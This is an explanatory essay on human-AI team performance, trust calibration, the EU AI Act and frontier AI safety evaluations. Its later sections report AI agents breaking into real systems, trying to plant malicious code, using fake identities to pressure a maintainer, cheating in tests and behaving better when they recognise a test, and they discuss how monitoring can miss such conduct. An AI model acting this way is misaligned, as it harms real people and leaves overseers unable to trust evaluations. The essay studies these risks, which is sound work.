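*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A positive g in the table means the combination did better.

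| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

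People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but on average the combination was less accurate than the better of the two alone. It outperformed both mainly when the people were more accurate than the AI. In one series of experiments, the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

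To reach 90% accuracy on the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they accepted all its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people are worst at supervising AI on tasks where it is much better than they are, and there are more such tasks every year.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The researchers therefore suggest studying other factors more, such as how to divide a task between a person and an AI. The finding is a reason not to expect explanations to help in general, but results varied enormously between experiments, so a particular explanation or display might still work well.

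Nearly all of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which includes language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract their results, and covered 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

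This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because people can make such gains simply by agreeing more often with a more accurate AI. Having the person and the AI do different parts of the task was associated with better results on both comparisons. But all these links are exploratory, because experiments that differed in one respect often differed in others too.

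### Guessing what else a model can do

In these experiments the researchers chose the task, but people who use a language model also have to decide which tasks to give it, often after seeing only a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people judge from such answers what else a model can do. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

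For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change what people expected of its answer to the other. When expectations did change, they changed predictably, and more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. But many of people's inferences were wrong. For example, seeing a model calculate an economic quantity made people more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which the model then got wrong.

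Such inferences can make a better model more dangerous. Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can only do arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will naturally trust it with single-variable ones. It will therefore make more mistakes for this user than the first model would, even though it can do everything the first can.

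To test this on real models, the researchers trained a program to predict people's expectations and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. If users gave a model any question they thought it more likely than not to get right, GPT-4 matched their expectations best. If they required 99% confidence because mistakes had serious consequences, GPT-4 matched them worst, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The difference is small, the expectations were a program's predictions, and all eight models are now obsolete. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those models, because any model that gives several impressive answers in a row will raise people's confidence in it on other tasks, including any it can't do.

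### When nobody reveals the right answer

In both experiments led by Bansal, participants found out after every case whether they had been right. People often don't get that feedback at work. A nurse may see within days whether a patient has developed sepsis, but a lawyer may never learn that a model misread a statute. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had little chance to learn from false alarms before they faced a real decision.

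In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. People often get these questions wrong, and students in a preliminary test averaged 47%. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, which was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

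When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two. People could not tell from the conversations alone that one model always misled them.

Jones and colleagues found that people mostly began with high trust and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Participants followed language models more often than human advisers (83% versus 65%), and flattery was the tactic most closely linked to persuasion. The experiment was harder than most real work in some ways, since participants could not look anything up, the questions were difficult to judge by intuition, and few models in use are wrong every time. But a model that is wrong only occasionally gives its users even less evidence to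 learn from, and people look things up only if they already have doubts.

An employer can supply some of the missing feedback by mixing in cases with known answers and showing staff the results. The employer would also learn how often staff accept wrong advice, which may not be clear from their opinion of the system. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which changing the task changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they said they trusted it.

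### The case for systems that explain and express doubt

Learning from feedback takes time that some operators don't have. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, consider a military coalition that forms quickly to deal with a new threat. An analyst may have to use another country's AI for the first time, on data unlike any it was trained on, when every decision matters. The analyst doesn't have months to learn the system's error boundary, so the system has to provide, with each answer, the information needed to judge whether to trust it.

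They propose that an AI system should give both an explanation and an estimate of its uncertainty, because each covers a weakness of the other. In their example, an AI identifies an enemy vehicle and its explanation highlights the camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, so the identification may be wrong. If another vehicle has a pattern that was not in the training data, the explanation could be meaningless, but the analyst would see a high uncertainty estimate and know not to rely on the identification.

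This is an argument rather than an experiment, and the evidence supports one of its two parts better than the other. The evidence for expressing uncertainty is fairly good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which expressing uncertainty helped people identify unreliable advice, made them think more carefully and reduced over-reliance. *Is That Clear?* cites a similar result for language models that express doubt in the first person. The beer-review experiment is also encouraging, because people who saw the AI's confidence outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. But everyone who got the AI's advice also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much the confidence display contributed.

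However, an intervention can reduce reliance without making it more accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment with 400 people that tested three ways of making users more careful: highlighting the words for which a language model's uncertainty was high, displaying a permanent warning, or having the model imply its answer instead of stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not improve people's ability to rely on the model only when it was right. Some participants became more confident after poor decisions.

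The proposal also depends on the system's uncertainty estimates being accurate on unfamiliar data, where calibration tends to get worse. The camouflage explanation works only because the analyst already knows something that exposes the error. This fits the finding about sources and contradictions, and suggests that explanations help when checking them is easier than solving the problem. The proposal is therefore most convincing for experts who can check an explanation quickly, and less convincing for people who use an AI because they lack that expertise.

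Developers can also tell operators beforehand where a system does well or badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving them short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Operators would not have to discover the error boundary alone or judge a persuasive explanation under pressure, but developers would first have to find the cases the system handles badly.

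### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this information compulsory for *high-risk* AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions that cover a system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act does not cover purely military systems such as Patriot.

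Article 13 comes close to requiring a description of the error boundary, as far as the developer knows it, which should help most when errors follow a simple pattern. Article 14's point about over-reliance is harder to put into practice, because the experiments give little reason to think a warning will help people tell good advice from bad. Neither article requires anyone to tell overseers afterwards whether they were right to accept or overrule the system's output.

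Neither article applies yet. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

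One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. Only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The July amendment also weakened a duty that already applied to organisations that develop or use AI. They previously had to ensure their staff had enough AI literacy, but now have to take measures to help staff develop it.

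## Anthropic's 2026 risk report: when the system may recognise the test

The AI Act's duties concern risks that a developer knows about or could foresee. Companies that build the most capable language models also have to judge the risk that a model will deliberately help to cause a catastrophe. This has never happened, so their judgement depends heavily on how models behave in tests, and some models can recognise a test.

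Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) sets out one such judgement. Anthropic published it on 14 August, but it covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most important were Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use.

### What Anthropic claimed

The report's section on misalignment covers a model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with those systems or with the organisation's decisions. It excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Anthropic lists eight ways such tampering could lead to disaster. For example, a model might falsify safety research, poison its successors' training data, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

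Anthropic divides the misalignment that might cause such harm into three kinds. *Known* misalignment is any that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown *pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs, so testers should come across it. Unknown *context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind,

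risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic rates these terms in words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's assessment | Chance that safeguards prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

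Most of these ratings also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, which Anthropic defines as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and control them. If a model can't act in secret, the fact that nobody has seen it commit sabotage is good evidence that it hasn't. Anthropic bases the claim on tests in which models did poorly at reasoning or acting without leaving signs that an overseer would notice. But models' written reasoning is becoming a less informative record of how they reach their answers, so this evidence may soon weaken.

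Anthropic also draws on its experience with earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. Its researchers have deliberately trained misaligned models, and those models' misbehaviour was not subtle. The company monitors much of the work its models do for its staff. It argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt.

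On these claims alone, Anthropic would have called the risk "very low", as it did in February. It chose "low" because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident, which happened during a British government test in July.

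The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating but not with much of the reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he doubts that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, because Anthropic overlooked three break-ins by its models during evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He also objects to treating the list of eight pathways as complete. Anthropic wrote the list and then explained how it had dealt with each item, so its success on those items is weak evidence about dangers that nobody listed.

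### METR's review

On 20 October METR published an outside assessment of this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company's data. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. During Anthropic's check, METR made minor changes in response to comments but did not change its conclusions.

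Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

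Those two conclusions are compatible. Someone who doesn't trust a smoke alarm can still believe the house is not on fire, because it is built of stone and nearly empty. But that belief is no reason to trust the alarm once the house is full of furniture.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of only the public version would therefore have been too reassured, with no way of knowing it.

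Anthropic has since announced new terms that give independent evaluators more information, but they came too late for this review. METR had much more access when it reviewed a different part of the report, on the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, whereas Anthropic had said they had not.

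### Why arguments from inability weaken

METR's agreement relied on the argument that the models could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. Anthropic would also like to be able to argue that its models behave well enough not to attempt one, even if they were capable of it.

An argument that a model is unable to cause harm doesn't require knowing the model's goals, as long as the argument holds. For example, a system that can't write working code can't sabotage a company's software. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, used this kind of argument to defend its tests. One of its main claims was that the model was unable to undermine Anthropic's alignment assessment, partly because the model was not very reliable on complex tasks.

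Better models make this kind of argument weaker, and the change can be abrupt. Suppose that a harmful plan has ten steps, all of which have to succeed. A model that manages each step 60% of the time completes the plan 0.6% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the plan 35% of the time:

0.6¹⁰ = 0.006

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

The model has become half as good again at each step and nearly 60 times as likely to carry out the plan.

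Anthropic's argument about monitoring also depends on inability, though less obviously. If a monitor has a 10% chance of noticing each harmful attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it notices at least one of k attempts is

1 − 0.9^k

This is 96% for a less capable model that needs 30 attempts, but only 27% for a model that needs three, even though the monitor is just as good. Improving the model can therefore make an unchanged safeguard less effective.

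Testers are also finding it harder to establish what a model can't do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set a limit from these tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In an open-ended research task, for example, the model chose poor measures of success. But METR based this judgement partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic. A failed test also shows inability only if the testers elicited the model's best work.

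An argument from good behaviour can still hold as models improve, since a far more capable model could in principle be just as well behaved. But it requires evidence of how the model behaves when it could do harm, and most of that evidence comes from tests.

### What a passed test is worth

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate is the same in testing and in use. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, that assumption is false, and running more tests of the same kind does not make it true.

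Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests and never misbehaves in those. In the rest, and in real use, it misbehaves at a rate p. Testers will see a failure in any one trial with probability (1 − s)p, so the chance of a clean run is

(1 − (1 − s)p)ⁿ

and setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − s)n)

If the model recognises none of 300 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%. If it recognises 90% of them, only about 30 tests count and the limit rises to 10%. At 99%, only about three count, and the tests rule out almost no failure rate.

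Testers could correct for this if they knew s, but the available measurements, including those based on a model's activations, are too rough. The tests that a model fails to recognise may also reveal little about the behaviour testers care about. A model might not recognise a dull coding exercise as a test but immediately suspect one if it finds an unguarded password. Its behaviour in the exercise then shows little about what it would do with a real password.

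The same problem appears when someone tries to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before any testing, that a model is dangerous in use but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If a dangerous model would recognise every test, it would pass all 300, just as a safe model would, and the probability that this one is dangerous would stay at 5%. If a dangerous model would instead fail to recognise one test in 20, and misbehave in a tenth of those, it would pass all 300 only 22% of the time, so a clean record would lower the probability to about 1%. Tests are therefore still useful if a dangerous model would sometimes fail to recognise them.

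Anthropic argued in August that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment, though it listed among the report's limitations that awareness might be more common than it believed. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine the assessment quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerous. A dangerous model would have the most to gain from telling tests apart from real use, so a low average rate of awareness in well-behaved models would not be very reassuring. In March, METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was also that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment.

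A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that behaves well only when it thinks its actions have real consequences may do harm when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

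### A British test that reached real people

The incident whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet reviewed took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do at their best.

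In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but noted that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on a person being alert.

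The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do such things elsewhere. The filters were off, the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

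In August, AISI could not say when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real and not part of the exercise, and described the evidence as mixed. It then replayed the scenario under different conditions and published the results on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

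These results make it less likely that a simple misunderstanding caused the attacks, but they don't rule it out. A tester can easily add a sentence saying that a target is real, and a model that suspects a test may not believe it. The results are clearer evidence against relying on what a model says about its own conduct, because the model's answers showed that it could recognise the harm but did not predict whether it would attack.

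AISI also replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Training may have improved their behaviour, or they may have become better at spotting this kind of test, and the attack rate alone can't show how much each contributed.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of August, attributed this incident and the three earlier ones to a failure of operational security and to two faults in Anthropic's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published on the same day as AISI's replays, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Motivated reasoning would fit what AISI found, since a model could recognise a harm in general and still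 justify an exception when the harm would help it finish its task.

The incident is consistent with the Risk Report, which concluded only that catastrophic harm was unlikely. But it shows that a model can deceive real people without any long-term plan against its developers. AISI concluded that the agent acted this way to complete its assigned task.

### Counting how often agents cheat

Evaluation awareness makes good test results less reassuring, but failures are still informative. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed leading models in simulated high-stakes jobs and found that some agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Developers can investigate and correct such behaviour without first knowing how common it is. A model may have treated some of these scenarios as fiction, but the British incident shows that it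 won't necessarily behave better with real people.

Testers can also compare models. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. According to the tracker and a report on its results by the news site East Money, agents cheated in these shares of runs across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
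| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Someone choosing an agent to work unsupervised has good reason to prefer a model from the top of this table to one from the bottom. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. An operator could work around the first model's weakness by not giving it that kind of task, so the results for each scenario are more useful than the average. A model may also rank higher than it deserves if it recognises these scenarios as tests more often than other models do.

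Testers don't catch all the cheating either. In its own July study, AISI counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules expressly prohibited. Another language model read the record of each run and flagged violations, and AISI checked this monitor against examples people had found by hand. Because the monitor could miss cases, AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. If a monitor like this caught 80% of cheating and raised no false alarms, a recorded rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 5%. It is harder to correct for kinds of cheating that neither the monitor nor the people checking it recognised.

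### Making tests more like real use

If a model can't tell a test from real work, its behaviour in the test should be a better guide to how it behaves in real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models act as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed cases of the models sabotaging its research. This test is more relevant to Anthropic's concerns than an ethics quiz would be, because the models had the kind of work and opportunity that the Risk Report describes.

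Testers can also take records of real work, remove anything private, and let a new model continue from a person's request. Such a test has few of the usual signs of an invented scenario. But it covers only situations that have already come up, which are unlikely to include a rare opportunity to do serious harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour.

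Testers can also measure how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. They can write two versions of the same scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and run the model many times on both. If it misbehaves in 1% of runs with the signs and 6% without them, the 1% figure is a poor guide to real use. Equal rates are some reassurance, though the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

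Realistic tests also carry risks. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and the agents used it to approach real people. AISI now plans to limit and justify such access, and to monitor evaluations as they run so it can stop an agent in time. Soon after the incident, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic as calling for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate increasingly capable agents safely. Testers will have to build imitations of the internet that models mistake for the real one, and models are improving quickly.

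### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Even a perfectly realistic test may be too small to reveal rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to learn more from a small set of prompts.

For each prompt, the researchers estimate the probability p that it will produce a harmful reply, rather than only recording whether it did. They call p the prompt's *elicitation probability*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they can calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful text even if it never does. For behaviour that can take many forms, they estimate p by repeatedly sampling the model's replies to the same prompt.

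Most prompts have a negligible elicitation probability, and the danger comes from a few with unusually high ones. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the share of prompts above a given score follows a simple pattern:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ a − bψ

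The researchers estimate a and b from the highest-scoring prompts in their sample. They then extend the straight line to find the score that only one prompt in a million should exceed.

In practice, this means that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps doing so, the forecast is:

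| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Testers who ran each of their 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. From the forecast, they would learn that a million prompts would probably include one that produces the harmful reply about once in 60 attempts. They could then look for such prompts or strengthen the safeguards before releasing the model.

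Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power. They found that the method could predict whether such behaviour would emerge at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used to make the forecast. This is a large improvement over counting failures, but the sampled prompts must resemble the ones users will send. The method would miss a behaviour that depends on a trigger absent from the sample, because the other prompts' scores may not reflect it.

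Evaluation awareness can bias the method's results in the same way. If a model is less likely to misbehave when a prompt looks like a test, every probability the researchers measure will be too low, and so will their forecast for a million prompts. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate rare failures from a model's structure instead of its behaviour, which might avoid this error. But Winer notes that its estimator would also need a description of the inputs the model will receive, and nobody has a complete description for a general-purpose model.
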